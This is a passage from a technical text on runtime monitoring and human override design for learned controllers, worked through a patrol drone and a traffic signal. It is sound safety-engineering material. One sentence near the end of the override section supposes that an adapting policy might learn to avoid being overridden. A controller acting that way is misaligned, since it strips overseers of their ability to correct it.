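Stern suggests that intersections share their counts to expose false ones, though his team did not test this. If an upstream signal counts 10 cars leaving for the next intersection and a camera there reports 30 arriving, at least one count is wrong. Stern also mentions averaging across intersections, which would reduce the error but not remove it. With three estimates of 10 cars and a false one of 30, the average is 15, while the median is still 10. Neither comparing nor combining counts works if the attacker controls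 the server that collects them and can make them all agree. The limits on green and waiting times should therefore run on the local controller's own clock, which false traffic data cannot change.

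## Monitoring the controller in service

A fallback helps only if something triggers it in time. The drone's geofence monitor and the signal's timers react when a fixed limit is close, but many problems don't break a limit at first. Fog may hide cars from a camera, a sensor may start to lag, or a policy may slowly get worse as traffic changes. To catch these problems, a team has to watch four things separately.

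| Question | Main methods | What they assume |
|---|---|---|
| Are conditions inside the operating domain? | Range checks; distance from training data | The sensors measure what matters, and unfamiliar data looks different |
| Can the sensors be trusted? | Consistency checks between sensors | The sensors do not share a fault |
| Does the policy behave as it did in testing? | Model ensembles; conformal prediction | The test data resembles service data |
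| Are outcomes getting worse? | Change detection on a running statistic | The normal level is known and fairly stable |

### Unfamiliar conditions and faulty sensors

A range check compares each reading, such as wind speed or traffic volume, with a declared limit. It is simple and reliable, but it cannot detect an unusual combination of readings that are each within their limits. For example, a quadrotor normally tilts further the faster it flies, so high airspeed with very little tilt suggests a faulty sensor or an unusual wind.

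Measuring the distance from the training data can catch such combinations. One common measure, the Mahalanobis distance, takes account of how readings usually vary together. For readings $x$, with average $\mu$ and covariance matrix $\Sigma$ in the training data, the score is

$$z = (x-\mu)^{\mathsf T}\,\Sigma^{-1}(x-\mu).$$

Suppose airspeed and tilt have a correlation of 0.9. If both are two standard deviations above average, $z$ is about 4. If airspeed is two above and tilt is two below, $z$ is 80. The method assumes that normal data forms one roughly elliptical cloud. Traffic data may instead have one cluster for rush hour and another for night, and a point halfway between them would then be scored as perfectly normal.

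Camera images are harder to monitor. Kapoor, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) argue in *Runtime Monitoring of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems via Embedding Temporal Logic* that a rule-based monitor needs extra learned modules to turn images into simple readings, and that these modules are often brittle. They propose instead comparing the image's embedding, a list of numbers that a neural network uses to summarize it, with the embeddings of reference images. This works only if the network gives safe and dangerous scenes clearly different embeddings.

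*DEEDEE* (2025) separates sensory anomalies, which alter the readings, from semantic ones, which alter how the world behaves. The two need different responses. The fallback must stop using the drone's satellite position if it is wrong, but if the wind has changed, the position is still good and the drone may need more room to brake.

### Whether the policy still behaves as tested

Engineers can check the machine's behaviour by training several models to predict the next state from the current state and the controller's command. Large prediction errors mean that the machine no longer responds as it did in testing. Disagreement between the models suggests that they had little training data for the situation. The level of disagreement is not a probability of failure, though, and models trained on the same data can all make the same wrong prediction.

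In *OOD-RL-Bench*, Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew (2026) compared eight detectors on a simulated lunar lander flown by an RL policy. They fitted the detectors to 30 normal flights, then tested them on 20 flights with each of nine kinds of fault. No detector was best at everything. One that used statistics from a sliding window of readings detected sensor noise and missing readings almost perfectly, while an ensemble of prediction models was best when the lander's physics changed.

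None of the detectors did well when readings arrived late, because a late reading looks normal on its own. The detector that ranked this fault best took an average of 323 steps to raise an alarm, and flights ended 334 steps after the fault began. An extra 0.3 s of delay would use up most of the example drone's 5 m margin, so its designers should timestamp every reading and measure the delay directly, which is much easier than inferring it from the drone's behaviour.

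### Why most alarms are false

Even an accurate detector raises mostly false alarms when real problems are rare. Suppose one decision in 10,000 is truly outside the operating domain, and a detector catches 99% of these but also raises an alarm on 1% of normal decisions. In a million decisions, 100 are outside the domain and the detector catches 99 of them. It also raises about 9,999 false alarms, so the share of alarms that are real is

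$$\frac{99}{99 + 9{,}999} \approx 1\%.$$

The policy at the example intersection makes a decision every 5 s, or 17,280 a day. These lead to about 173 false alarms and fewer than two real ones. If every alarm switched the signals to the conventional plan, about seven switches an hour would be unnecessary.

Requiring several alarms in a row, or agreement from a second detector, removes most false alarms. The figures below assume that false alarms are independent and that the second detector is as accurate as the first.

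| Rule | False alarms | Added delay |
|---|---|---|
| One alarm | 173 a day | None |
| Two in a row | 1.7 a day | 5 s |
| Three in a row | One in 58 days | 10 s |
| Both detectors at once | 1.7 a day | None |
| Both detectors, twice in a row | One in 16 years | 5 s |

The benefit of requiring several alarms in a row depends on how long real problems last. If the decisions outside the domain come in five-minute episodes, such as during a heavy shower, there is one episode about every 35 days. Requiring three alarms in a row then catches practically all of these episodes, and about 62% of alarms are real. If each problem lasts for only one decision, the same rule misses them all.

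False alarms are rarely independent, since low sun, for example, can confuse a camera for minutes. If each false alarm has a 50% chance of being followed by another, runs of three or more occur about 22 times a day, compared with once in 58 days if alarms were independent. A second detector helps most if it uses a sensor that low sun does not affect, such as radar.

A 10 s delay is acceptable at the intersection because the local controller still enforces its timers, but the drone covers 150 m in that time. If the drone's monitor checked ten times a second, waiting for three alarms in a row would add a delay of only 0.2 s, or 3 m. But readings a tenth of a second apart are nearly the same, so a false alarm is likely to repeat. The drone's geofence trigger should therefore act on a single check, and only slower decisions, such as ending a patrol early, should wait for repeated alarms.

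The assumed detector is also better than the ones researchers have tested. When Mittag and colleagues set each detector to catch 95% of abnormal moments, the best one raised false alarms on an average of 38% of normal moments. At that rate, the intersection would have more than 6,500 false alarms a day. The average covers very different faults on one simulated lander, but it is a good reason to measure a detector's error rates on each important fault before relying on it.

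### Conformal prediction and its weak point

Conformal prediction sets an alarm threshold from past errors without assuming how those errors are distributed. Suppose the drone's software predicts its position two seconds ahead, and engineers record the largest error on each of 99 test flights. They set the threshold at the 90th smallest of these errors, say 1.8 m. The next flight's largest error then has at least a 90% chance of staying within 1.8 m, so a larger error may mean that something has changed.

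The guarantee requires the new flight to be *exchangeable* with the test flights, meaning that it was equally likely to appear anywhere in the sequence. The guarantee is also an average over all flights. If one flight in ten is windy, the threshold could hold on 95% of calm flights but only 45% of windy ones and still hold on 90% overall.

A controller can break exchangeability by acting on the predictions. Suppose past data shows that queues on a side street rarely exceed 12 cars, so a signal policy shortens that street's green phases. The queues get longer, and the old data no longer describes them. *High Probability Risk Control for Online Policy Learning* (2026) calls this feedback covariate shift, where past data shapes the policy, which then shapes the next data. *Robust Conformal CBF and CLF Controllers via Iterative Policy Updates* (2026) notes that a threshold is directly valid only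 for the policy that produced its calibration data.

The errors can make the predicted regions too small or too large. Binny and Dixit (2025), in *Who Moved My Distribution?*, simulated vehicles that react to one another. They calibrated the predictions once, then let the controller use them to keep its distance. With three vehicles, the true position fell outside the predicted region 40.4% of the time, against a target of 10%. With two vehicles and a target of 15%, it fell outside only 0.3% of the time, and the controller was so cautious that the vehicles sometimes got stuck. Retraining and recalibrating over several rounds lowered the rate to 7.1% with three vehicles and raised it to 4.1% with two.

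Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates*, widen the safety distance whenever the policy changes. If $q_j$ is the threshold measured under policy $\pi_j$, the distance for the next policy must satisfy

$$r_{j+1} \ge q_j + \beta\,\lVert \pi_{j+1}-\pi_j\rVert,$$

where $\beta$ limits how strongly others respond to a change in the controller's actions. In a simulation of a car and a pedestrian, leaving out the second term made coverage drop to near zero in the early rounds. In a simulation with several quadcopters, leaving it out did little harm, because the other drones had learned to avoid collisions and barely changed their behaviour. The correction is sound if $\beta$ is right, but it would be hard to establish for human drivers.

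Other methods adjust the threshold continually in service. *Distributed Interactive Conformal Prediction for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) points out that one of them guarantees only a long-run average. With a 5% error target, such a method could make no errors for 19 days, be wrong all day on the 20th, and still meet that target. A conformal threshold is a sensible way to set an alarm if the team recalculates it for each policy release. However, the percentage attached to it is weak evidence for a safety case when other road users react to the controller.

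### When the sensors cannot tell

Sometimes the readings are the same in a safe situation and an unsafe one. If the side street's counting software reports no cars at 3 am, the street may be empty or the counter may have failed. Wan, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation*, prove that no monitor can get around this. Let $\alpha$ be the chance that the monitor allows an action when it is unsafe, and $\beta$ the chance that it blocks the same action when it is safe. Let $\delta$ measure how well the readings distinguish the two situations, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (perfectly). Then

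$$\alpha + \beta + \delta \ge 1.$$

If the sensor readings are identical in the safe and unsafe cases, a monitor that allows the unsafe action at most 1% of the time must block the safe one at least 99% of the time. Even with $\delta = 0.5$, it must block the safe action at least 49% of the time. An additional sensor can lower these limits, but better software cannot.

The paper reports no experiments, but its practical advice is useful. Engineers can rule out the unsafe situation by design, choose an action that is safe in both situations, or hand control to the fallback. For example, a night-time recall on the side street is safe whether or not the counter works.

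Wan and colleagues also warn about retries. Suppose a monitor wrongly accepts 5% of unsafe commands, and the policy proposes another command after each rejection. If the errors are independent, the monitor has a 40% chance ($1-0.95^{10}$) of accepting at least one of ten unsafe commands, and a 92% chance with 50. The monitor should either work out the whole set of safe commands before the policy chooses, as the signal software does with phase pairs, or hand over control after the first rejection.

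### A monitor for a taxiing aircraft

*Statistical Analysis and Runtime Monitoring for an AI-based Autonomous Centerline Tracking System* (He and Schumann, 2024) gives one of the more detailed examples of rules for monitoring a neural network. He and Schumann worked at NASA's Ames Research Center on an uncrewed aircraft that uses a wing camera to follow a runway's centre line. The network estimates how far the aircraft is from the line and which way it points, and a simple controller uses these estimates to steer.

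An analysis tool called SYSAI first ran the system in a flight simulator to find where it failed. The network had been trained only on images from 9 am. It performed well around midday, but after 2 pm the aircraft's own shadow fell on the runway and the system effectively stopped working. Dirt on certain parts of the lens also made one network fail, although that network did better overall than another that was less sensitive to dirt.

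He and Schumann turned these findings into rules for R2U2, a monitoring tool that runs on board. The rules cover all four questions in this section's first table:

- The system may operate only between 9 am and 2:30 pm.
- The camera image must not be too dark, too bright or too blurred.
- The network's output must not freeze or jump around.
- The aircraft must not be near the right edge and pointing further right for more than 10 s.

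If dirt appears in a critical part of the image, the monitor switches to the less sensitive network, or to a conventional fallback if neither network is good enough. The rules allow short interruptions to avoid too many false alarms, and they limit how often the system may switch.

Each rule refers to something an engineer can measure and explain, which makes this monitor a good model for the example drone. There is less evidence that it works, because He and Schumann report how the networks performed under each condition but not how often the monitor missed a problem or raised a false alarm. The time limit also looks too loose, since performance was already falling at 2 pm.

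### Early signs that outcomes are getting worse

Operators need warning signs that occur far more often than crashes.

For the drone, the most useful indicator is the share of flights with a takeover, which the safety case caps at one in ten. Suppose the normal rate is one in 50, and the operator investigates after four takeovers in a block of 50 flights. This would happen in about 2% of blocks at the normal rate, and in 75% if the rate had risen to one in ten. At ten flights a day, the operator would probably detect such a rise within five days.

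The smallest geofence margin on each flight and the charge left after landing can give earlier warning. If the drone usually stops with 5 m to spare and the margin shrinks to 3 m over a month, its brakes, its sensors or the typical wind may have changed, even though it has never crossed the boundary. Baheri and colleagues propose calculating a similar margin in flight. Their monitor would use precomputed tables of how far a drone could move from each range of speeds and accelerations, because the full calculation is too slow to run on board.

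At intersections, hard braking is the indicator of crash risk with the best evidence. In *From Lagging to Leading*, Li, Shahane and colleagues (2026) compared braking data from Google's Android Auto with ten years of police-reported crashes in California and Virginia. Hard braking occurred on 18 times as many road segments as crashes did, and segments with more of it had higher crash rates. The association was much stronger in Virginia. If their model uses natural logarithms, twice as much hard braking goes with about 17% more crashes there, but only 1.4% more in California. The study compared different places, so it does not show that a rise in braking at one intersection predicts more crashes there.

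A roadside camera can count the braking events. *Measuring Braking Behavior Using Vehicle Tracking and Camera-to-Satellite Homography Rectification* (Fleischer, Sirikanchittavon et al., 2026) reports counts from two intersections in Key West, Florida, where braking peaked at about 57.5 and 15.5 events an hour. The paper classes braking above 0.4 g as severe and 0.25–0.4 g as moderate. The example's yellow time assumes a comfortable stop at 0.31 g, which falls in the moderate range, so an operator should count only severe events to keep ordinary stops from dominating the total.

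Camera range is another problem. Fleischer and colleagues cite research on eight intersections in which braking more than 400 feet (122 m) before the stop line was strongly associated with rear-end crashes. At their own sites, 95% of the braking they detected began within 47 m of the line at one site and 67 m at the other. A camera like theirs would miss much of the braking linked to rear-end crashes.

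Three other indicators cover different harms. Red-light running may rise if the policy often ends a green light just as a group of cars arrives. Near misses, measured by time to collision, can show conflicts between turning drivers and pedestrians. The longest wait of any vehicle or pedestrian reveals a neglected side street that average delay would hide.

### Detecting a slow change

A daily limit on these counts misses small, lasting increases. The cumulative sum, or CUSUM, adds them up. With $e_t$ as today's count, $\nu$ as the normal average and $k$ as an allowance for ordinary variation, the running total is

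$$g_t = \max(0,\; g_{t-1} + e_t - \nu - k).$$

Suppose the intersection normally has 20 severe braking events a day, the allowance is 3, and the alarm goes off when the running total reaches 30. If the average rises to 26 events a day, the total grows by about 3 a day and triggers the alarm in ten days. If the average rises to 40, the alarm goes off after two days. A single day with 40 events adds only 17 to the total, so it does not trigger the alarm by itself.

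CUSUM assumes that the normal average is known. Snow or a nearby road closure can trigger an alarm even when the policy has not changed, so the operator should compare the intersection with similar ones under conventional control. The choice of statistic also matters, since CUSUM did no better than chance on average in Mittag and colleagues' tests, even though several of the faults were lasting.

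If a CUSUM monitor runs long enough, it will eventually raise a false alarm. *Monitoring for Shifts at Unknown Times* (Liu, Prinster and Orabona, 2026) improves a method that has a stronger guarantee. The method tracks the money of an imaginary gambler who starts with one unit and bets that the data has changed, and it raises an alarm if the total reaches 100 units. While nothing has changed, no bet is favourable, so the chance of a false alarm is at most 1% however long the monitor runs, plus a small allowance for error in the reference data.

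This protection delays detection. The gambler loses money during a long normal period and must win it back before the method can signal a change. With an earlier version of the method, the typical delay was about nine times as long when the change came after 4,000 normal observations, which take less than six hours to collect at one every 5 s. Liu and colleagues' version detected late changes two to five times faster. However, the guarantee assumes independent observations, and traffic counts 5 s apart are not independent. Daily totals would fit the assumption better but would make detection slower.

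A monitor that keeps updating its baseline can miss a slow decline in performance. *WATCH* (2025) proposes a monitor that adapts to mild changes, raises an alarm for harmful ones and helps diagnose the cause. This could reduce nuisance alarms as traffic grows, but the operator should also keep a fixed record from the release tests for comparison.

### Logs and thresholds

To explain an alarm, the operator needs a record of what the policy received and what it did. Each entry should include the time, policy version, sensor readings, the policy's command, the command that reached the equipment, and the monitor's scores. At 1 kB per decision, one intersection produces about 17 MB a day, so the operator has little reason to discard any of it. Video takes far more space, so the operator could keep only the minute before and after each alarm.

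Software can check every log the same day. A safety engineer who did not develop the policy should review all takeovers and confirmed alarms, plus a random sample of ordinary operation. The team should also set the thresholds before release, when there are no alarms to silence. A reasonable set for the two examples would be:

| Trigger | Automatic response | Before the policy returns |
|---|---|---|
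| Drone's position sensors disagree | Last resort that does not need the faulty sensor | Repair and a test flight |
| Drone is outside its declared conditions | Patrol ends and the drone flies home | Conditions are back within limits |
| Four takeovers in a block of 50 flights | All drones with that policy stop flying it | The safety team finds the cause and repairs the case |
| Drone leaves its geofence | All drones with that policy stop flying it | Full investigation |
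| Three unfamiliar-condition alarms in a row at the intersection | Conventional plan takes over | Ten minutes without an alarm |
| Severe-braking total reaches 30 | Conventional plan takes over | An engineer rules out the policy as the cause |
| A wait exceeds the limit | Conventional plan takes over | An engineer finds out why the local controller allowed it |

Some triggers withdraw the policy from every machine because all copies have the same weakness, while others affect only one machine because the likely cause is local, such as a broken sensor. The table covers only automatic responses. An alert that a person has to act on needs an even lower false-alarm rate.

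### Testing the monitor

Like a conflict monitor, the software monitor can fail without visible sign. The operator should therefore feed it a known fault, such as a frozen image, every day and treat a missing alarm as a failure of the monitor. The test must not use the live control channel, because that could trigger a real takeover.

Before release, the team needs a larger set of staged faults that nobody used to tune the detector. If the monitor catches 300 out of 300, the team can be 95% confident that it misses fewer than 1% of faults like those. The set must include mild faults, because they can be much harder to detect. When Mittag and colleagues made a large change to the lander's physics, the best detector raised false alarms on 17% of normal moments when set to catch 95% of abnormal ones. For a small change, the false-alarm rate was 70%.

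The timing of the faults can also make a detector look better than it is. In the same study, one detector's scores rose towards the end of every flight, even without a fault. Because the faults also came late, its performance was rated 0.90 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. When the researchers compared faulty and normal flights at the same point in the flight, the rating dropped to 0.54. Similarly, a team that staged all its camera faults at night could approve a monitor that detects only darkness.

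## Designing the human override

Monitors can respond to most alarms automatically, but some problems still need a person. A human override is a person's ability to stop, replace or redirect the controller in time to prevent harm. Timing is the hard part when nobody is watching, because someone first has to receive an alert, understand it and get a command to the machine.

### Five overrides and their limits

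An override can range from stopping one machine to withdrawing a policy from the whole fleet. Each kind is a safety function, so it needs a time limit and an allowed failure rate. The table gives reasonable values for the two examples. The time limit runs from the alert until the machine receives the command.

| Override | Drone | Limit | Intersection | Limit | Allowed failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
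| Stop | Brakes and hovers | 5 s | Flashes red, if the lamps cannot be trusted | 1 min | One in 10 |
| Choose a safe mode | Flies home | 15 s | Runs the conventional plan | 3.5 min | One in 20 |
| Redirect | Patrols somewhere else | 1 min | Serves a chosen street next | 1 min | One in 10 |
| Take manual control | A pilot flies it | 30 s | A police officer runs it from the cabinet | 30 min | One in 10 |
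| Withdraw the fleet | Every drone stops using the policy | 10 min | Every intersection stops using the policy | 10 min | One machine in 1,000 |

Manual control is often a poor override for a drone. An operator who rarely flies by hand and is watching delayed video could easily crash a drone that could have flown itself home.

A failure rate of one in ten can be acceptable for the override because it is only an extra layer of protection. If the operator misses one emergency in ten, the fallback fails in one in 1,000, and these failures are independent, both fail in one emergency in 10,000. The failures are not independent if the operator's map and the fallback use the same faulty satellite position.

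### The time budget

Suppose the operator needs 5 s to notice an alert and act. The drone travels 75 m in that time, and the fallback takes over 50 m from the geofence. The alert therefore has to come at least

$$15 \times 5 + 50 = 125\ \text{m}$$

before the boundary. The same distance applies to a crane or any other fixed obstacle, so a person can prevent only hazards that somebody or something detects about 125 m ahead. Faster ones belong to the fallback.

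This rules out most of the patrol area. In a square geofence 400 m across, only 14% of the area is at least 125 m from every side. If the operator takes 10 s, the required distance grows to 200 m, and only the exact centre qualifies.

Moving hazards need even more warning. The gap between the drone and a helicopter approaching head-on at 50 m/s shrinks by 325 m in 5 s. If the drone then takes 8 s to descend 40 m, the gap shrinks by another 520 m, so the alert has to come when the helicopter is about 850 m away. A human override is much more useful for problems that develop over minutes, such as a crowd gathering under the patrol route.

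A traffic centre has more time than a drone operator to override a controller. If a policy lets through four fewer cars a minute than arrive, an empty 150 m lane behind the signal, which holds about 20 cars, fills in about five minutes.

| Step | Time taken | Queue afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Software confirms that the queue is growing | 60 s | 4 cars |
| Operator notices the alert and checks the camera | 90 s | 10 cars |
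| Operator chooses the conventional plan and sends it | 60 s | 14 cars |
| Controller finishes the pedestrian crossing, yellow and all-red | Up to 25 s | 16 cars |

The new plan takes effect after almost four minutes, about a minute before the queue reaches the previous junction. A 35 s green then clears 16 cars. But if the operator is busy with another intersection for two minutes when the alert arrives, the lane fills before the new plan takes effect. The rule against releasing cars into a full lane then has to contain the jam without help from the traffic centre.

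### How quickly people take over

The best-known measurements come from automated cars and are several years old. In *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles* (2017), Eriksson and Stanton asked 26 drivers in a simulator to take back control when prompted, with no emergency. The median time was about 4.5 s for drivers who were monitoring the car and about 6 s for those reading a newspaper. Individual times ranged from about 2 s to 26 s. If the example drone's operator took 26 s, they would need 440 m of warning.

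Those drivers would miss a 5 s limit far more than one time in ten. An operator with an urgent alarm and a single button should be quicker, but the team has to measure this on the real console. Some robot studies leave out the delay. *AURA* (2026), which estimates how much human help a robot needs on city streets, assumes in its main comparison that a person takes over instantly. For the example drone, that assumption would leave out 75 m of travel.

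Complacency makes responses slower and less reliable. In the classic 1993 experiment, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh had 40 people perform a simulated flight task in 30-minute sessions. The participants steered and managed fuel by hand while automation looked for system faults. After about 20 minutes, those whose automation stayed equally reliable throughout, whether at a high or low level, were much worse at noticing its misses than those whose automation varied in reliability. People monitored the automation well when that was their only task.

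Those participants missed faults when they had other tasks, as an unattended drone's operator usually does. The safety case therefore shouldn't assume that anyone will spot trouble on a screen. The system has to raise an alert, and enough of its alerts have to be real for people to keep responding to them.

### How many drones one person can supervise

*GURU* (2026), a paper on automating drone teams, notes that US rules for small civil drones allow one person to pilot only one aircraft at a time without a waiver. It also cites a 2023 field study by Adams and colleagues in which one person supervised 100 robots of different kinds. The supervisor's measured workload repeatedly crossed an overload threshold, so the study is better evidence that one person can command such a group than that one person can keep it safe.

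*Effects of Swarm Size Variability on Operator Workload* (Hunt, Landowska and colleagues, 2026) tested what happens when the number of drones changes. Its 34 participants watched 7-second clips of 4 to 24 simulated drones. One drone vanished partway through each clip, and participants had to report which of four colours it was and rate their workload from 1 to 7.

Adding or removing two drones made little difference to accuracy, but people tended to report a higher workload after a small decrease than when the number stayed the same. Adding eight drones at once lowered accuracy, and removing eight raised it. Hunt and colleagues suggest that large changes could help clear the leftover workload, but for a safety operator this makes sense only for large decreases. If more drones have to join, they should join a few at a time.

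The researchers acknowledge that the participants were members of the public doing a task that software could do better. They expect real operators to spend more of their time assigning tasks and handling new problems. The results therefore don't give a maximum number of drones, which depends mostly on how often each drone needs help.

Suppose each drone calls the operator once an hour on average, and each call takes two minutes. If calls are independent, the chance that one of $N$ drones calls while the operator is busy with another is roughly

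$$1 - e^{-(N-1)/30}.$$

That is about 10% with four drones and 26% with ten. Four drones therefore use up the whole one-in-ten allowance, even if the operator is never late for any other reason. With 100 drones, the operator would have 200 minutes of work every hour. If each drone called only once every ten hours, the same operator could supervise about 32.

False alarms count as calls, so a monitor that raises fewer of them can increase the number of drones one operator can supervise more than a better screen can. The calculation is optimistic because calls cluster. A gust front or a satellite fault may affect every drone at once, and an operator helping them one by one would reach most of them too late, so the console needs a single command that sends them all home.

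It also helps to call a person only for decisions that software cannot make well. *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (2026) argues that human attention is most informative where the automation has no safe action or no trustworthy evidence. The drone could call when two position sensors disagree or when there are people on its landing site, but it doesn't need to call about a routine low battery.

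### Remote and delegated oversight

EASA (2026) is working out what oversight should mean when no pilot is involved. In June 2026 it released a concept paper that proposes extending its guidance to reinforcement learning and to level 3, or "advanced automation", the highest of its levels for aviation AI. Level 3 systems may operate "with limited or no real-time human end-user intervention". According to EASA's announcement, the human end user may be remotely present or not present at all.

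*When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), a blog post that summarizes the paper's opening chapters, describes two forms of oversight for level 3. Under *remote oversight*, a person steps in only when the system raises an alert. Under *delegated oversight*, an independent "operational oversight system" does the monitoring in place of a person. Both are meant to satisfy the EU's legal requirement for human oversight.

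Remote oversight suits the example drone when problems develop slowly and alerts come early enough. EASA asks whether the expected human role is realistic in both normal and abnormal operations, and warns that simply placing a human in the loop is not enough. A plan that relies on an operator to save a drone 60 m from its geofence fails that test, because the operator has less than a second before the fallback acts.

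Whether delegated oversight counts as human oversight is debatable. In its favour, people decide in advance what the monitor should enforce, and the monitor can check the drone ten times a second without fatigue. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) also describes human oversight broadly, as structured human decisions at defined intervention points, and includes AI-assisted oversight among the methods.

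ECA and IFALPA, which represent European and international airline pilots, want something stricter. They say that humans must retain full control and accountability in all operations. In Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, ECA adds that human operators must remain the sole decision-making authority. Pilots have an obvious interest in saying so, but their position has some merit. A monitor checks only for what its designers listed, and a person might notice something they left out, such as a street festival under the route.

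Delegated oversight is essentially run-time assurance. It can be very effective, but calling it human oversight can lead engineers to count the same protection twice. If they assume in a safety case that the geofence monitor fails once in 1,000 times, then count the same monitor again as the "overseer", they will calculate a combined failure rate of one in a million without having added any protection. The overseer should be counted separately only if it has its own sensors and software.

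People still need to set the monitor's limits, review its takeovers and be able to withdraw the policy from every drone. They can then fairly be said to oversee the fleet, even though nobody oversees individual flights.

The Singapore Consensus suggests relaxing approval requirements as a system demonstrates reliability. This is reasonable for a frozen policy with a long record. But a long clean record may make operators less alert, so the team should test them more often as their duties shrink.

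### Which command wins

The team has to decide in advance what happens when two commands conflict. A sensible order would be:

| Priority | Drone | Intersection |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Motor cut-off and parachute circuit | Conflict monitor |
| 2 | Avoidance of other aircraft | Minimum greens and clearance times |
| 3 | Geofence and battery fallback | Police officer at the cabinet |
| 4 | Operator | Approaching ambulance |
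| 5 | Learned policy | Traffic centre |
| 6 | | Learned policy |

The fallback takes priority over the operator because a mistaken command could send the drone across its geofence. But the fallback may also be wrong, for example if it is flying the drone home using a false position. The operator should therefore be able to choose another last resort, such as landing at once, but not cancel the fallback and resume the patrol.

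Operators also need to know whether a command worked. A "stop sent" message shows only that the console sent the command, so the drone should also report that its speed is falling. With a 0.5 s delay and braking at 3 m/s², it should be 3 m/s slower 1.5 s after the command arrives. If it isn't, the console should immediately offer the next option. At the intersection, the confirmation should come from the lamp voltages, because the software could report a new plan while the old lights stay on.

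### Police control at the intersection

A police officer can see a crash, a funeral procession or a burst water main that the policy has not detected and the traffic centre's staff don't know about. The officer typically opens a small panel on the cabinet, switches the signal to manual and presses a button to move it from one green to the next.

The button should only request a change. If an officer presses it just as a pedestrian steps off the kerb, the controller still has to complete the pedestrian clearance, yellow and all-red, so the side street gets its green 18.3 s after the press. An officer who expects an instant response may press again, and a second stored request would cut the next green short. A light should show that the controller has accepted the request, and the controller should ignore further presses until the change is complete.

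Officers rank above approaching ambulances in the table because they may have waved people into the road. They can also keep a side street waiting beyond the normal limit, since they can see who is waiting there. Manual mode should still expire. If nobody presses the button for five minutes, the cabinet could sound a warning and, a minute later, return to the conventional plan. Otherwise, an officer who forgets to turn off manual mode before driving away leaves one street on red until somebody reports it.

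This override cannot replace the one at the traffic centre. If an officer needs 15 minutes to arrive and the queue grows by four cars a minute, 60 more cars will be waiting by then.

### Lost links

A remote override fails whenever the communication link fails. If a drone's link is down for 1% of its flying time, remote commands will fail at least about 1% of the time, however quickly the operator responds.

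The drone must detect when it has lost its link to the ground station. The station could send a short signal twice a second. After 2 s of silence, the drone would brake and hover, and after another 30 s it would fly home, or sooner if its low-battery rule requires it. The drone travels 30 m during the 2 s of silence, but the geofence monitor runs on board and works without the link.

Old commands can be dangerous when the link returns. An instruction to turn left around a crane may send the drone into the crane if it arrives 20 s late. Each steering command should carry a time stamp and expire after about a second, but an order to fly home can stay valid for the rest of the flight.

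Withdrawing a policy from a whole fleet raises a similar problem, because some machines will be out of contact. An intersection that stores its policy in its own cabinet could keep running a withdrawn policy until contact is restored. A better design makes permission to use the policy expire after ten minutes unless the traffic centre renews it, so even a machine that misses the withdrawal stops using the policy.

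### Returning control to the policy

Handing control back to a learned policy after an override can be dangerous. Conrad, Panda and colleagues (2026), in *Interruption-Aware Recurrent Reinforcement Learning for UAS Navigation Under Temporary Overrides*, simulated a drone crossing a 20 m square among ten moving aircraft. The drone received data about them only intermittently, so its policy relied on memory of earlier data. The researchers ran each flight twice from the same starting conditions, once normally and once with another controller in charge for a second or two. In 15% of pairs, the interrupted drone collided after the policy regained control, but the uninterrupted one did not.

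The override moved the drone and also disturbed the policy's memory, which kept updating while the drone carried out commands the policy had not chosen. To separate the two effects, the researchers copied the memory from an interrupted flight into its uninterrupted twin without changing the twin's position, and collisions rose by 4.6%. Long interruptions did more harm than short ones. One 2 s override turned a successful flight into a failure in 48% of pairs, compared with about 30% for four overrides of 0.5 s.

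Wiping the policy's memory when the override ended made collisions more common, because it also discarded useful information. Three designs cut the collision rate from 15% to 4–6% by giving the policy an input that showed whether another controller had replaced its last command, and processing that input separately from the sensor readings. The ordinary policy had trained with the same interruptions, so training with interruptions alone does not explain the improvement.

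These figures may understate the danger, because they leave out pairs with a collision during the override or within 1.5 s of its end. The simulation was also two-dimensional, and the drone flew at a tenth of the example drone's speed. In a small test with one human operator and 40 flights per design, the share of flights lost to the interruption fell from about 65% to 21–25%.

The example drone can use the same release condition after a human override as after a fallback takeover, so the policy regains control only once the drone has stopped at least 20 m inside the trigger point. The drone could then fly at no more than 5 m/s for the first 30 s to keep its stopping distance short. After an override longer than any in the policy's training, the drone should fly home and land so that the policy can start the next flight with its memory cleared.

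The person who ends the override should also have to confirm that its cause is gone. A policy that keeps learning after deployment might learn to avoid being overridden, which is a separate problem.

### Misuse and drills

Anyone who can override a controller can also misuse that power. A useful rule is to let one authorized person make a machine more cautious but require two to relax a limit. One operator could send a drone home, but widening its geofence or restarting a withdrawn policy would need a second person's approval. Some cautious commands are harmful when sent to many machines at once. An attacker could order 100 drones to land or set a whole city's signals flashing, so such bulk commands should also need two people.

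The override needs regular drills because real emergencies may be too rare to keep operators in practice. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) contrasts checklists, which are simple but may be ineffective, with empirical tests, which take far more resources. An inspector can use a checklist to confirm that the console has a stop button, but needs a timed drill to find out whether a busy operator presses it within 5 s.

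Drills should come without warning during ordinary shifts, using either a spare drone over empty land or a simulated one on the console. As with the drone's takeover rate, the team needs 29 successful drills in a row, or 46 drills with only one failure, to claim a failure rate of at most one in ten. At one drill a week, 29 drills take more than half a year, so the team should do most of them before release.

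The log should record the purpose of each intervention. *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* warns that, without this record, a single intervention can count simultaneously as a safety measure, training data and evidence of autonomy. Fewer takeovers may also mean only that people have shifted their effort to corrections and audits.

If operators keep missing the 5 s limit, the team should raise the limit instead of repeating the drill until they pass. With a 10 s limit, the drone needs 200 m of warning, so the team can no longer rely on the operator in the safety case for anything that appears closer than that.

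## Letting the controller adapt after release

Most of the evidence described so far, from simulated flights to override drills, comes from testing one version of the policy. Online adaptation replaces that version, sometimes within seconds. Operators have good reasons to want adaptation, since a frozen policy cannot learn to handle worn batteries or new traffic patterns. How much of the evidence still applies depends on what the designers let the adaptation change.

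### How far the behaviour can move

The table ranks five kinds of adaptation by how much they change tested behaviour, from least to most. A gain is a number that sets how strongly a controller responds to an error.

| What changes in service | How far behaviour can move | Evidence that survives |
|---|---|---|
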